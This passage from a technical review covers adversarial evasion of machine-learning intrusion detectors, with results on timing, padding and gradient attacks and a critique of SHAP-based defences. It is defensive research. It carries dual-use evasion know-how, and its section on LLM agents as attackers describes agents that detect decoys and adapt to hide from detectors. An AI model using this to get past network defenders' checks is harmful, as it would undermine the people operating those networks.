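In the first section's three-feature example, FGSM removed the alert by lowering outbound bytes, packets per second and duration together, from (1.2, 0.8, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.5, 0.1). An intruder stealing files would still have to send the same number of bytes, and sending them at a lower rate takes longer. Slowing the transfer might produce (1.2, 0.5, 0.6), which scores 0.6 and still raises an alert.

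Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, described this problem in general terms, with Android malware as their main example. Let $z$ be the original traffic, $T$ the attacker's changes to it, $\varphi$ the software that extracts features, $x = \varphi(z)$ the original row and $\delta^*$ the edit the attacker would like to make. Then

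$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

The extra term $\eta$ contains changes the attacker didn't want but can't avoid, called side-effect features. In the example, $\delta^*$ is (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3) and $\eta$ is (0.3, 0, 0.5). Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they may help or hurt the attacker, who usually can't calculate them in advance. Some rows match no traffic. For instance, a flow with a fixed number of packets can't last longer while every gap between its packets shrinks.

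Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real objects impose. A detector that withstood every feature edit a sender could cause would therefore be safe from evasion. The benchmark experiments don't show that a detector meets this standard, because they limit the size of each edit to ε, and real senders have no such limit. Splitting the stolen files across two connections would reduce the bytes and duration of each flow, perhaps by much more than 0.3. A test with a small ε therefore omits some rows that real senders could easily produce, and it also includes many that they couldn't.

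Researchers often acknowledge the first of these problems but proceed with their experiments. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves attack flows towards the average benign flow and keeps them within plausible bounds, but states that a real attacker might not be able to produce the modified flows.

### Four constraints on an attack

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs a problem-space attack to state four constraints, one of which is the set of available transformations. For example, an intruder can delay or pad the packets that an infected laptop sends, but can't directly change the replies from the server under attack.

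The attack must also preserve its semantics, meaning that it must still do its harm. For example, spreading out the packets of a flood may hide it but also stop it from overwhelming its target. *PLAA* (2026) handles this by training a program to alter packets one at a time and penalising the program when the traffic no longer works as an attack. This penalty is weaker evidence that the altered attack works than running it and checking.

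An altered object is plausible if it looks normal to a person who inspects it. If a factory sensor that had reported every two seconds for years started reporting at erratic intervals, its traffic would be implausible even if every packet were valid.

The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing, since ordinary software may undo the attacker's changes before they reach the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial inputs crafted in memory lost some or all of their effect just from being saved as packet files and read back.

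### Altered traffic against Kitsune

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, ran one of the first systematic traffic-level tests. Their attacker knows nothing about the classifier and never sees its output. A neural network proposes benign-looking feature vectors close to those of the malicious traffic. A search then tries different packet timings and extra packets until the modified traffic's features come close to one of these vectors. The attacker never deletes or reorders the original packets, may add at most one packet for every two originals, and may make the traffic last up to five times as long as the original.

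The main target was Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of many small autoencoders. The table gives the share of malicious traffic that was detected at first but escaped detection after it was altered.

| Traffic | Attacker knows all the features | Attacker knows none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet | 99% | 83% |
| Fuzzing | 99% | 83% |
| Port scan | 98% | 36% |
| SSDP flood | 79% | 53% |
| Password guessing | 72% | 50% |
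| Distributed flood | 56% | 33% |

An attacker who has to guess the features does worse, sometimes much worse, but still gets a third or more of the traffic through. The distributed flood was hard to hide because its anomaly scores started many orders of magnitude higher than those of the other attacks. The evasion attack cut those scores by more than 99.99%, but 44% of the traffic still exceeded the threshold.

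Han and colleagues also checked whether the altered attacks still worked. They replayed the traffic in a test bed of virtual machines and compared the results with those of the original attacks, such as the eight open devices that the botnet malware had found. The final effect was the same in all six cases, although the floods lost some bandwidth. This is better evidence than any feature-space experiment provides. But they prepared the traffic offline, and a live attack would also have to cope with machines that respond to each change.

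Results varied widely among detectors. An isolation forest flags points that random splits separate easily. When the attacker knew the features, the botnet traffic evaded an isolation forest that used Kitsune's features only 34% of the time. Detectors that used flow features were somewhat harder to evade than those that used packet features.

The evasion rate also counts individual packets, but an intruder wants the whole operation to go undetected. Kitsune originally flagged roughly 7,400 of the 8,079 malicious botnet packets. An evasion rate of 99.4% leaves about 40 of them still flagged, and an analyst who investigates one may find the botnet.

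### Timing attacks on industrial networks

In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (October 2026), Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi tested a more restricted attacker, who changes only the timing of packets. The detectors cut traffic into two-second windows and compute five features for each, such as the packet count and the average gap between packets. Moving a packet across a window's edge changes the features of both windows without changing the packet's contents. The attacker sends no queries and trains no model, and the shifts stay within the flow's normal variation in timing.

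They changed timestamps in recordings from two industrial datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense, and recomputed the features from the packets. The table gives success rates for eight of the fourteen attack categories when timestamps were shifted by up to one second.

| Recorded attack | Random forest | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT distributed denial of service | 0% | 0% | 0% |
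| ToN-IoT scanning | 0.2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| ToN-IoT ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| DataSense malware | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| DataSense reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| DataSense denial of service | 79% | 91% | 81% |
| DataSense distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |

The range from 0% to 96% mostly reflects how the packets in each flow are spread over time. The timing change can matter only if a flow spans several windows and has packets near their edges. The two DataSense attacks at the bottom of the table exhaust a server slowly by holding connections open, so their windows contain few packets and the attacker can sometimes empty one. An empty window produces no record, and Ennaji and colleagues count it as a success, though they also calculate a rate that excludes such windows. The packets moved out of the empty window are now in a neighbouring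 one, which may still raise an alert two seconds later.

As with Kitsune, the evasion rate for a single window overstates the chance that a whole connection escapes notice. If a connection has 30 windows that would otherwise each have raised an alert, and each escapes independently with probability 0.96, all 30 escape only 29% of the time.

Large shifts are also easier to catch. A clock-drift detector missed 92% of the altered ToN-IoT backdoor traffic when shifts could reach a tenth of a second, and 34% when they could reach a full second. The high success rates in the table are for the one-second limit. A competing attack that repeatedly queried the detector succeeded more often on the backdoor traffic, but it used 29,120 queries, which an operator might well notice.

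Ennaji and colleagues also checked whether the altered windows were arithmetically possible, and their check flagged up to 48% of the ransomware windows. Features computed from an actual list of packets can't be arithmetically impossible, so the check must also flag traffic that is merely unusual. A more serious limitation is that editing timestamps in a recording doesn't affect the rest of the traffic. On a live network, a late request delays the reply, and the other machine may time out and close the connection.

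### Why sceptics consider evasion impractical

In the position paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry found no concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to evade intrusion detection, according to elShehaby and Matrawy (2026). Their own paper, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, draws on a review of attacks published since 2022 to explain why this might be so.

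They argue mainly that an outsider lacks the necessary access. An outsider can't read or edit the feature row, and doesn't know which features the detector uses or how it rescales them. Many supposedly black-box attacks still assume the attacker knows the feature list. The outsider can't see the detector's labels either, because an IDS sends its alerts to the operator. An attacker with enough control over the IDS to read its output could simply use trial and error, and that level of control would be a more serious problem for the operator than adversarial examples.

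elShehaby and Matrawy accept that outsiders have three possible routes, but see a drawback in each. Blind changes to the traffic may make it easier to detect. Watching response times and processor load for hints about the detector takes long access to the network, and both also vary for unrelated reasons. Training a substitute detector requires suitable data, and the published attack they examined assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training set.

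They add that a real detector changes over time. To test this, they trained three detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and retrained them daily on a random sample of all the data so far. The attacker had full knowledge of the first day's model and used FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD to edit feature rows. Against that model, PGD cut a neural network's accuracy from 99.7% to 75% and a linear support vector machine's from 99.8% to 15%. Against the next day's model, the same attack left the neural network's accuracy at 94.6% and the support vector machine's at 99.8%. The retraining data contained no adversarial examples.

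This is the sceptics' most interesting result, but the accuracy figures make the recovery look more complete than it was. The neural network detected all the unaltered attacks. When the attacks were altered with PGD, it missed 50% of them on the first day, 10% after one retraining and 14% after two. Even a 10% miss rate might be enough for an intruder with several infected machines.

The support vector machine's complete recovery is also surprising. In Alatawi's experiment, examples crafted on a neural network often fooled a random forest, and yesterday's and today's versions of a linear detector should be more alike than those two models are. The days in this dataset contain different attacks, so the new training data may have changed the model unusually much, which could partly explain the recovery. Retraining on two samples from the same day would test this.

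### Simple changes without gradients

The sceptics' evidence concerns sophisticated attacks, which an intruder may not need. elShehaby and Matrawy themselves expect that retraining won't stop blind changes, which don't depend on the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly concedes that a malware attacker who doesn't compute gradients could try random modifications and keep the best one. That method needs feedback, which is easier to get from a file scanner that anyone can run than from an IDS inside someone else's network.

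Purely blind changes sometimes work. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024) repeated an attack by Apruzzese and others that adds a little random padding to packets, testing it with real malware traffic against four detectors. The padding evaded a support vector machine 23% of the time over TCP and 39% over UDP. It evaded a convolutional network 38% of the time over UDP and never over TCP. It never evaded a random forest or an ordinary neural network.

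Han and colleagues' baselines were just as uneven. Randomly spreading out the botnet packets in time hid 63% of the detected traffic from Kitsune, but less than 1% from an isolation forest using the same features. An intruder who doesn't know which detector is in use can't predict which result to expect.

The industrial timing attack requires more knowledge of the target than blind padding but less than a gradient attack. The attacker must know roughly how long the window is but doesn't need access to the detector. Ennaji and colleagues argue that retraining the classifier may not remove the weakness, because it comes from how the software divides traffic into windows.

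Both sides therefore agree on a good deal. The sceptics have a strong case that FGSM and PGD are poor models of real intruders, and that expensive defences against them may waste money. But they haven't shown that learned detectors are hard to evade. The experiments suggest that low-effort changes succeed against some detectors and fail against others. The risk of failure is a serious problem for an intruder with one chance, but much less so for one with hundreds of infected machines.

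### What incident records can reveal

An incident record can show that an intrusion occurred, and sometimes which tools the intruder used. If the victim kept the raw packets, investigators can run them through the detector again and confirm that it missed the attack. Explaining the miss is harder, because the intruder may have disguised the traffic, or the detector may never have been good at recognising that kind of attack.

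The records also leave out intrusions that nobody discovered, and successful evasion makes discovery less likely. Suppose that 10 of 100 intruders disguise their traffic. The IDS catches 80% of the ordinary intrusions and 10% of the disguised ones, and victims discover a fifth of the rest in other ways, such as from a ransom note. The records will contain about 76 ordinary intrusions and 3 disguised ones. Disguised intrusions make up under 4% of the records, although they were 10% of the total, and investigators might not recognise that those three were disguised.

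The lack of known gradient attacks is therefore evidence that they are uncommon, but we can't use it to estimate how uncommon. Captured attack software would be more informative than alert logs, because the purpose of code that trains a substitute detector is clear whether or not the attack succeeded. Simple padding or delays would be harder to interpret even in captured software, since ordinary software does both.

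### AI agents as attackers

Traffic-level evasion is difficult in large part because it requires skilled labour, and AI agents might lower the cost of that labour. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes large language model agents that probe a network, run exploits, interpret the results and revise their plans without human help. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) contrasts such agents with fixed scripts. A script may keep attacking a decoy machine, while an agent can use signs of deception to decide that the machine isn't worth the effort. Spotting a decoy is a different task from evading a learned detector, but both require an attacker to notice indirect evidence of a defence and adapt.

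Agents considerably weaken the sceptics' argument about effort. An attacker has to work out which packet changes are valid, keep the attack working and adjust it for each network. An agent could do much of this repeatedly with little effort. Agents may also weaken the argument from retraining. elShehaby and Matrawy assumed a delay of at least a day between learning about the model and attacking it. An agent that needed only an hour would usually face the same model it had studied, which missed half of the altered attacks.

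The argument about access holds up better. Like a human intruder, an agent doesn't know the detector's features or see its alerts. However fast it works, it is guessing unless the defender reacts visibly, for instance by blocking a connection or isolating a machine. Systems that block traffic automatically give this feedback, so they are probably more exposed to patient agents than systems that only alert an analyst.

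### Removing the features an attacker can change

If intruders can manipulate only some features, the detector could ignore those. elShehaby and Matrawy's perturb-ability score estimates how easily an attacker can change each feature with real packets:

$$PS(f) = \sqrt[5]{p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5}$$

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and a single zero makes the whole score zero:

- $p_1$ is 0 for addresses, ports, protocols and other fields that the connection needs, and 1 otherwise.
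- $p_2$ rises from 0.5 for a feature with two possible values to 1 for a feature with more than 255.
- $p_3$ is $0.5 + 0.5/2^k$, where $k$ is the number of other features that correlate strongly with this one.
- $p_4$ is 0 if the feature depends on the other machine's replies or on other flows and the attacker can't influence it, 0.5 if the attacker can influence it only with difficulty, and 1 otherwise.
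- $p_5$ is 0.5 for features such as averages, which depend on the whole flow, and 1 otherwise.

For example, the longest gap between outgoing packets has two correlated features and every other factor at 1, so it scores 0.91. The average gap has the same number of correlated features and scores 0.79. elShehaby and Matrawy class scores of at least 0.87 as high, so only the longest gap counts as highly perturbable. This distinction is debatable because a single long delay also raises the average. Of the 88 features in the improved CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 31 have high scores and 38 score zero.

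Training detectors on the zero-score features alone reduced F1 scores by at most 0.003 across four kinds of model and three datasets. The padding attack then failed every time, as one would expect, since the detectors no longer read the features that padding changes.

Replacing the other features with typical values in a detector already in use, without retraining it, was riskier. On the malware traffic, the support vector machine's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.44, and it missed 69% of unaltered attacks. The padding attack's success rate was 0% here too, so that number should be read alongside the detection rate. Adjusting the model's probabilities and alert threshold raised the F1 score on malicious traffic to 0.82.

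Two other experiments support the idea that changing a classifier's inputs can reduce evasion. Han and colleagues simulated their own attack, identified the 20% of features that it exploited most, and removed them. This reduced evasion by more than 50% in most cases and changed the F1 score by at most 5%, while adversarial training helped little and inconsistently. *NetGuise* (2026) describes a tool that disguises the first 30 packets of a connection from a censor's classifier. The tool succeeded 82% of the time when the classifier used those 30 packets, and 26% of the time when it used 100. It succeeded less than 3% of the time when the classifier used only the direction of each packet, which the tool's padding and delays can't change. The tool didn't adapt to either defence, so a redesigned version might do better.

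The loss of accuracy may not stay small outside the benchmarks. The detector keeps the protocol feature because its score is zero, and in UNSW-NB15 that feature is half of the shortcut that Flood and colleagues found. A detector can lose a third of its features and stay almost as accurate if the remaining features include a shortcut.

The score also assumes that the victim owns the machine at the other end of the connection. When an infected laptop sends files to a server that the intruder rents, the intruder chooses the server's address and port and writes its replies. The intruder can then easily change several features that have a score of zero.

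## Detecting crafted traffic from changes in explanations

A defender who can't remove every feature that intruders control can instead check which features determine the detector's labels. A crafted flow may look ordinary but be labeled benign for unusual reasons. Suppose a detector usually labels flows benign because of their ports and packet sizes, and the time between packets hardly matters. If it labels a new flow benign almost entirely because of that timing, someone may have adjusted the timing to get the label. To look for such cases, the defender computes an attribution for every flow, compares it with the attributions of clean traffic, and flags the flows whose attributions differ most.

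Checking SHAP values can't catch every crafted flow. For a given detector and reference, exact SHAP values depend only on the feature row. If an intruder's packets produce the same row as a benign connection, no test on the SHAP values can tell the two flows apart. Han and colleagues' attack on Kitsune came close to producing such a match by searching for packets whose features resembled benign ones. The defence therefore relies on crafted traffic producing rows that benign traffic doesn't.

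### From images to military networks

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) tests the idea on images. It starts from a theory that image classifiers use two kinds of evidence. Only a large change to the picture can remove robust evidence, such as the wheels of a car, but a small change can reverse the rest, which consists of faint patterns that people don't notice. An attacker limited to small changes can mostly alter only the faint patterns, so a wrong label should depend on them more than a correct label does.

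They computed SHAP values for the neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer, reasoning that these neurons represent higher-level features than pixels do. For small colour photographs, 64 neurons and ten classes gave 640 SHAP values per image. They then trained a second neural network to separate normal from adversarial images using these values. Its AUC was about 0.97 on both the photographs and handwritten digits. AUC is the chance that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

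The AUC stayed at about 0.97 when they tested the network on attacks they had left out of its training, a check that Alatawi's experiment lacked. The test was mild because they left out one combination of algorithm and distance measure at a time, so the training data could still include a closely related attack. They left adaptive attacks for future work.

*Explainable Adversarial Mitigation Framework for Zero-Trust Cyber Warfare* (Nkoro and colleagues, 2023) proposed combining explanation with adversarial defence in military networks. "Zero trust" means that the network does not trust a user or device just because it is already inside. The abstract reports an F1 score of 94%, a test loss of 0.264 and a detection time of 0.34 seconds for predicting attack types in simulations. It gives no detection rate for crafted inputs, and a model could reach an F1 score of 94% on ordinary attacks while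 missing every crafted one. If the 0.34 seconds is the time for one flow, a single processor could handle about 254,000 flows a day, roughly a quarter of the traffic in the first section's million-flow example.

*An interpretable approach for trustworthy intrusion detection systems against evasion samples* (2023) trained a convolutional network to recognise adversarial examples, with 99.46% accuracy, and used SHAP only after detection, to explain the network's decisions. The explanations may make the results easier for an analyst to read, but they did not help detect the attacks. The experiments below use SHAP for the detection itself.

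### A permitted range for each SHAP value

Güvenç Paltun, Fuladi and El Malki (2025), in *Robust Intrusion Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested a simple version at the telecoms company Ericsson. Their IDS protects a 5G base station from signalling storms, in which a device keeps requesting connections and never completes them. In their test network, one malicious device sent about 132 messages a second, more than the 90 the station could handle, and blocked the station in about 0.16 seconds. The IDS was an autoencoder trained on five features of normal traffic.

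The defence learns what SHAP values normally look like. During training, it computes the SHAP values of every input and records the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each feature $j$. In operation, it accepts a new input $x$ only if every SHAP value $\phi_j(x)$ stays within its range:

$$\mu_j - \lambda\sigma_j \;\le\; \phi_j(x) \;\le\; \mu_j + \lambda\sigma_j$$

The system flags an input if even one value falls outside its range. Güvenç Paltun and colleagues suggest $\lambda = 2$, which covers about 95% of the values if they are normally distributed. The system treats a flagged input as manipulated and changes its label without asking an operator.

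They tested the defence against BIM, a close relative of PGD, and compared SHAP with LIME and with permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model does. The paper gives only rates. The smallest test set that fits all of them has 189 inputs, 45 of them positive, which leads to these counts:

| Method | Caught, of 45 | False alarms, of 144 | Accuracy |
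|---|---|---|---|
| IDS alone | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| Permutation importance | 21 | 12 | 81.0% |
| LIME | 30 | 17 | 83.1% |
| SHAP | 45 | 14 | 92.6% |

SHAP flagged every crafted input, but it also flagged 14 of the 144 negatives (9.7%). Relabelling the flagged inputs therefore corrected 45 labels and made 14 correct labels wrong. This improved accuracy because nearly a quarter of the test inputs were positive. At the same error rates, relabelling would reduce accuracy if fewer than about 9% of inputs were crafted. If one input in a thousand were crafted, relabelling would introduce about 97 errors for each label it corrected.

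The rule also becomes stricter as the number of features grows. If each SHAP value of a clean input has a 5% chance of falling outside its range, and the $m$ values are independent, the chance of a false alarm is

$$P(\text{flag}) = 1 - 0.95^m$$

This is 23% for five features and 86% for 39. Real features are correlated, so the actual rate may be lower, as the 9.7% in this experiment was. Keeping the overall rate at 5% would require a $\lambda$ of about 2.6 for five independent features and 3.2 for 39, but the wider ranges would let larger changes by an attacker go undetected. The SHAP values of some features may also not be normally distributed. Those of a yes-or-no flag, for instance, may cluster around two points.

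This rule may not have produced the results in the table. The experimental part of the paper describes a different test, which uses a smoothed estimate of the distribution of SHAP values and a threshold on the distance from it. The network also contained no benign devices during the experiment, so the false-alarm rate may not carry over to a station serving thousands of ordinary phones. Finally, the attacks edited feature values directly, but a real intruder might have to slow the storm to fewer than 90 messages a second to make it look normal, and then it would no longer overload the station.

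### An autoencoder trained on explanations

When there are many features, a defender can check their SHAP values together instead of setting a separate range for each. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, using CIC-IoT2023, a dataset recorded from 105 smart devices. They trained a neural network to label flows benign or malicious and computed 39 SHAP values for each flow. They then trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the SHAP values of clean flows. The system flags any flow whose reconstruction error is above 0.02, the 99th percentile of errors on clean validation data.

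The table shows the errors on 10,000 clean flows and 10,000 crafted flows from each attack, alongside those of a baseline described as adversarially trained.

| Error | SHAP autoencoder | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on clean flows | 45 | 265 |
| Missed FGSM flows | 52 | 1,023 |
| Missed PGD flows | 0 | 790 |
| Missed DeepFool flows | 96 | 3,351 |

These are the best results of any network study in this section, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues state that they trained the baseline on FGSM examples, which contradicts their statement that both models are autoencoders trained only on clean data. It is also unclear whether the baseline received SHAP values or the original features, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from SHAP.

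The training data raises a larger doubt, because their formula selects only malicious flows, although elsewhere they just call the data clean. A successful evasion attack moves a flow's score across the threshold from malicious to benign, which also changes the sum of its SHAP values. If the 10,000 clean test flows were also malicious, the autoencoder could have separated them from the crafted ones largely by inferring the IDS's decision from the SHAP values. It might then flag much of the benign traffic on a live network too. Reporting a separate false-alarm rate for benign flows would settle this.

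Sharma and colleagues also examined which features became more important under attack. The gap between packets rose from 33rd to 2nd under FGSM, and the indicator for Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, rose from 37th to 10th under PGD. But their attribution table has identical columns for FGSM and DeepFool across all 39 features. The two attacks alter flows differently, and the autoencoder missed different numbers of the altered flows, so at least one column is probably a copying error.

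The Telnet result suggests a simpler way to catch these attacks. If PGD changes an indicator that should be 0 or 1 to 0.1, a one-line check that the value is 0 or 1 would catch the change without computing an explanation.

### Measuring how far an explanation moves

Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, measured how much an attack changes an explanation. They trained two recurrent neural networks, an LSTM and the simpler GRU, to sort windows of five consecutive flows from ToN-IoT into ten traffic classes. An FGSM attack with a budget of 0.1 cut the LSTM's accuracy from 96% to 61% and the GRU's from 96% to 51%.

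For each window $x$ and its altered version $x'$, they computed the average change across all $F$ SHAP values, which they call explanation drift:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F} \big|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x')\big|$$

Maseno and colleagues also counted how many of the most important features stayed the same. A simple rule flags a window if the drift is high or this overlap is low. On 2,000 windows, the rule had an AUC of 0.70 for the LSTM and 0.73 for the GRU. It caught about 72% and 71% of the positive cases and wrongly flagged 15% and 14% of the negative ones. A logistic regression on several measures of drift had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87, but this was in a test on only 100 windows, where the simple rule also did better than on the 2,000. They therefore recommend drift as an additional signal for monitoring, not as a complete defence.

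Even that recommendation goes further than the experiment supports, because the calculation requires the original window and a defender sees only the altered one. A defender who had both windows could find every change by comparing the features directly, without SHAP.

The negative cases also seem to be altered windows. In the smaller test, Maseno and colleagues labelled a case adversarial if the attack had changed the IDS's prediction and normal if it hadn't. In the larger test, the precision, recall and false-alarm rates imply that 37% of the LSTM cases and 47% of the GRU cases were positive, which matches the proportions of predictions that FGSM changed. The rule therefore probably separated successful attacks from failed ones, and its false-alarm rate on untouched traffic is unknown.

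Some drift is unavoidable when an attack succeeds. Because SHAP values add up to the output, the drift can never be less than the change in the output divided by the number of features:

$$D(x) \;\ge\; \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{F}$$

The rule may have partly detected the change in the output. Comparing drift with that change alone would show whether the explanations added anything.

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, compare each input with a copy that has a little random noise added, so they don't need the original input. They measure how much the classifier's raw outputs and integrated gradients change between the two, and compare both changes with thresholds learned from benign inputs. On an improved version of CIC-IDS2017, this method had an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99 against five attacks, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for a method that measures only how widely the attributions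 spread across features.

A defender can run this test on a live network, which is a clear advantage over explanation drift. Bhusal and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but they chose the amount of noise by trying several settings on a mixture of benign and adversarial examples. A defender who has never seen the attack can't tune the noise that way. The researchers also acknowledge that their attacks edited features directly and may have produced rows that no real traffic could. Most of their experiments used images, and on photographs an attacker who knew about the defence cut the method's AUC from 0.98 to 0.69.

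### When SHAP values only restate the features

For a linear detector, the range test on SHAP values is the same as a range test on the features. Let the score be $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and let $u$ be the reference row. Treating the features as independent, as in the first section's three-feature example, gives the SHAP values

$$\phi_j(x) = w_j\,(x_j - u_j)$$

Bhusal and colleagues derive a formula for integrated gradients in a one-layer network. When the network is linear, the formula reduces to the same product.

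Now let $m_j$ and $s_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ in the training data. The mean of its SHAP values is $\mu_j = w_j(m_j - u_j)$, and their standard deviation is $\sigma_j = |w_j|\,s_j$. Subtracting the mean removes the reference:

$$\phi_j(x) - \mu_j = w_j\,(x_j - m_j)$$

The range test then becomes

$$|\phi_j(x) - \mu_j| \le \lambda\sigma_j \;\iff\; |w_j|\,|x_j - m_j| \le \lambda\,|w_j|\,s_j \;\iff\; |x_j - m_j| \le \lambda s_j$$

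for every feature whose weight isn't zero. The weight cancels, and so does everything else that the detector learned. Computing SHAP values adds nothing to the test except that it ignores features the detector doesn't use.

In the three-feature example with $\lambda = 2$, the SHAP values can range up to 3, 2 and 1 in either direction. The altered flow's values are 1.35, 0.5 and 0.05, so it passes easily. The attack moved every feature towards the average, which made the flow more ordinary than before on both tests.

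An autoencoder preserves the effect of the weights. It is trained to keep the total reconstruction error small, so multiplying each feature by its weight makes errors on influential features count for more. That could be useful because those features can change the label. But for a linear detector, an engineer could get the same effect without SHAP software by multiplying the standardised features by the weights.

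The argument may also apply to part of Fidel and colleagues' experiment. The last step of an image classifier usually computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, then converts the scores to probabilities. If SHAP is applied to the scores, each of a neuron's ten SHAP values is a fixed multiple of the difference between its output and its average output. The 640 SHAP values would then contain no more information than the 64 neuron outputs. If SHAP is applied to the probabilities, this relation is no longer exact, but a second network trained on the neuron outputs is still the obvious comparison, and Fidel and colleagues didn't include one.

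SHAP can add something when features interact. Suppose that a detector's score is $x_1x_2$, where both features are standardised and independent. Revealing either feature alone leaves the expected score at zero, so each gets half of the product:

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \frac{x_1x_2}{2}$$

These values have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the permitted range is −1 to 1. A flow at (1.8, 1.8) is flagged because the combination of its features affects the score, giving SHAP values of 1.62, even though each feature is within two standard deviations of its average. A flow at (5, 0) passes because its extreme first feature doesn't affect the score, so its SHAP values are zero.

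Real detectors usually lie between these two examples. A neural network with ReLU units is linear within each region where the same units are active, and its behaviour changes when a flow crosses into another region. The noise test of Bhusal and colleagues depends on these departures from linearity. In a linear detector, the same noise would change the output and the attributions by the same amount for clean and crafted flows, leaving almost no difference for the test to measure.

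### The missing comparison

SHAP values are computed from the feature row and the intrusion detector, so they can't contain information about an attack that those two lack. They may still make the existing information easier to learn from. An experiment can test this by training the same adversarial detector once on SHAP values and once on the standardised features. Both versions need the same training flows, the same rule for setting the threshold and the same crafted flows. A third version trained only on the IDS's output would reveal shortcuts such as the one that may explain Sharma and colleagues' results.

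| Study | Input to the adversarial detector | Compared with | Same detector on raw features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidel and colleagues | SHAP values of neurons, on images | Published results of other methods | No |
| Güvenç Paltun and colleagues | SHAP values of five features | LIME and permutation importance | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | SHAP values of 39 features | A baseline with unclear inputs | Unclear |
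| Maseno and colleagues | Changes in SHAP values | A simple rule and a learned one | No |
| Bhusal and colleagues | Changes in outputs and integrated gradients | Spread of attributions | No |

None of the network studies described here clearly ran this control. Güvenç Paltun and colleagues came closest to isolating a cause, but their comparison shows only that SHAP worked better than two other explanation methods.

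Some results suggest that raw features might do well. The convolutional network that reached 99.46% accuracy used SHAP only to explain its results, and Alatawi's model for recognising attack tools didn't use attributions either. These studies used different data and attacks, so their figures can't be compared with Sharma and colleagues' results.

On images, Bhusal and colleagues compared their method with MagNet, an autoencoder that reconstructs the original input. MagNet had the higher average AUC on small handwritten digits, 0.94 against 0.83. The two were almost equal on one classifier of small photographs, at 0.79 and 0.80, and MagNet did far worse on large photographs, at about 0.35 against 0.79 or more. Bhusal and colleagues attribute their method's weakness on digits to the small number of pixels, but the method performed well on network flows, which have even fewer features.

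The network experiment did not include MagNet because it was designed for images. An autoencoder for flow features would have been an easy substitute, since Kitsune and many other anomaly detectors already use one. It would also have needed little computation. In the timings on images, MagNet took 0.0007 seconds per input and the proposed method took 0.0156, about 22 times as long. Maseno and colleagues also found explanations slow to compute, and limited their most detailed SHAP analysis to 100 windows.

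Analysts can also check a flag from the raw-feature control more easily. "The gap between packets is four standard deviations above normal" is easier to check against the traffic than "the gap's contribution to the score is four standard deviations above normal". If both tests catch the same attacks, the raw-feature test is therefore the more explainable one. A defender would also have to update the SHAP ranges each time the detector changed, because retraining can alter the weights, whereas the raw-feature ranges change only when the traffic does.

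### Ten crafted flows in a million

The base-rate problem is even worse for this kind of defence, because crafted flows are rarer than attacks in general. Suppose that a network carries a million flows a day, ten of them crafted. Assume that the SHAP autoencoder catches all ten and that its false-alarm rate of 0.45% holds for ordinary benign traffic. It then produces about

$$999{,}990 \times 0.0045 \approx 4{,}500$$

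false flags, and only one flag in 451 is real. The IDS in the first section's example already produced about 1,100 alerts a day from the same amount of traffic, so adding this defence would make the analyst's queue five times as long. At the 9.7% rate implied by Güvenç Paltun and colleagues' results, there would be about 97,000 false flags.

For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be no higher than one in 100,000. A test on 10,000 clean flows can't establish that. Even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 300 false flags a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent clean flows without a false alarm.

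Grouping flags by machine could help a great deal. Suppose 5,000 laptops send 200 flows each day, and all ten crafted flows come from one of them. At a false-flag rate of 0.45%, an ordinary laptop gets about one false flag a day, so a laptop with ten or more would stand out. If false flags were independent, it would be very unlikely for any other laptop to reach ten by chance.

False alarms from the same machine probably aren't independent. A new backup program or an unusual printer can produce hundreds of similar flows with the same odd explanation, which would make the machine involved look as suspicious as the intruder's. The network studies above count errors per flow or window, so their results can't show how often this would happen.

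## Using explanations to correct the detector and choose a response

A defender who suspects that the detector mislabelled a flow has to decide whether to repair the detector and what to do about the traffic in the meantime. Explanations may help with both decisions because they can point to the features behind the error, which the defender can then use as conditions in a firewall rule.

### An evasion attack run in reverse

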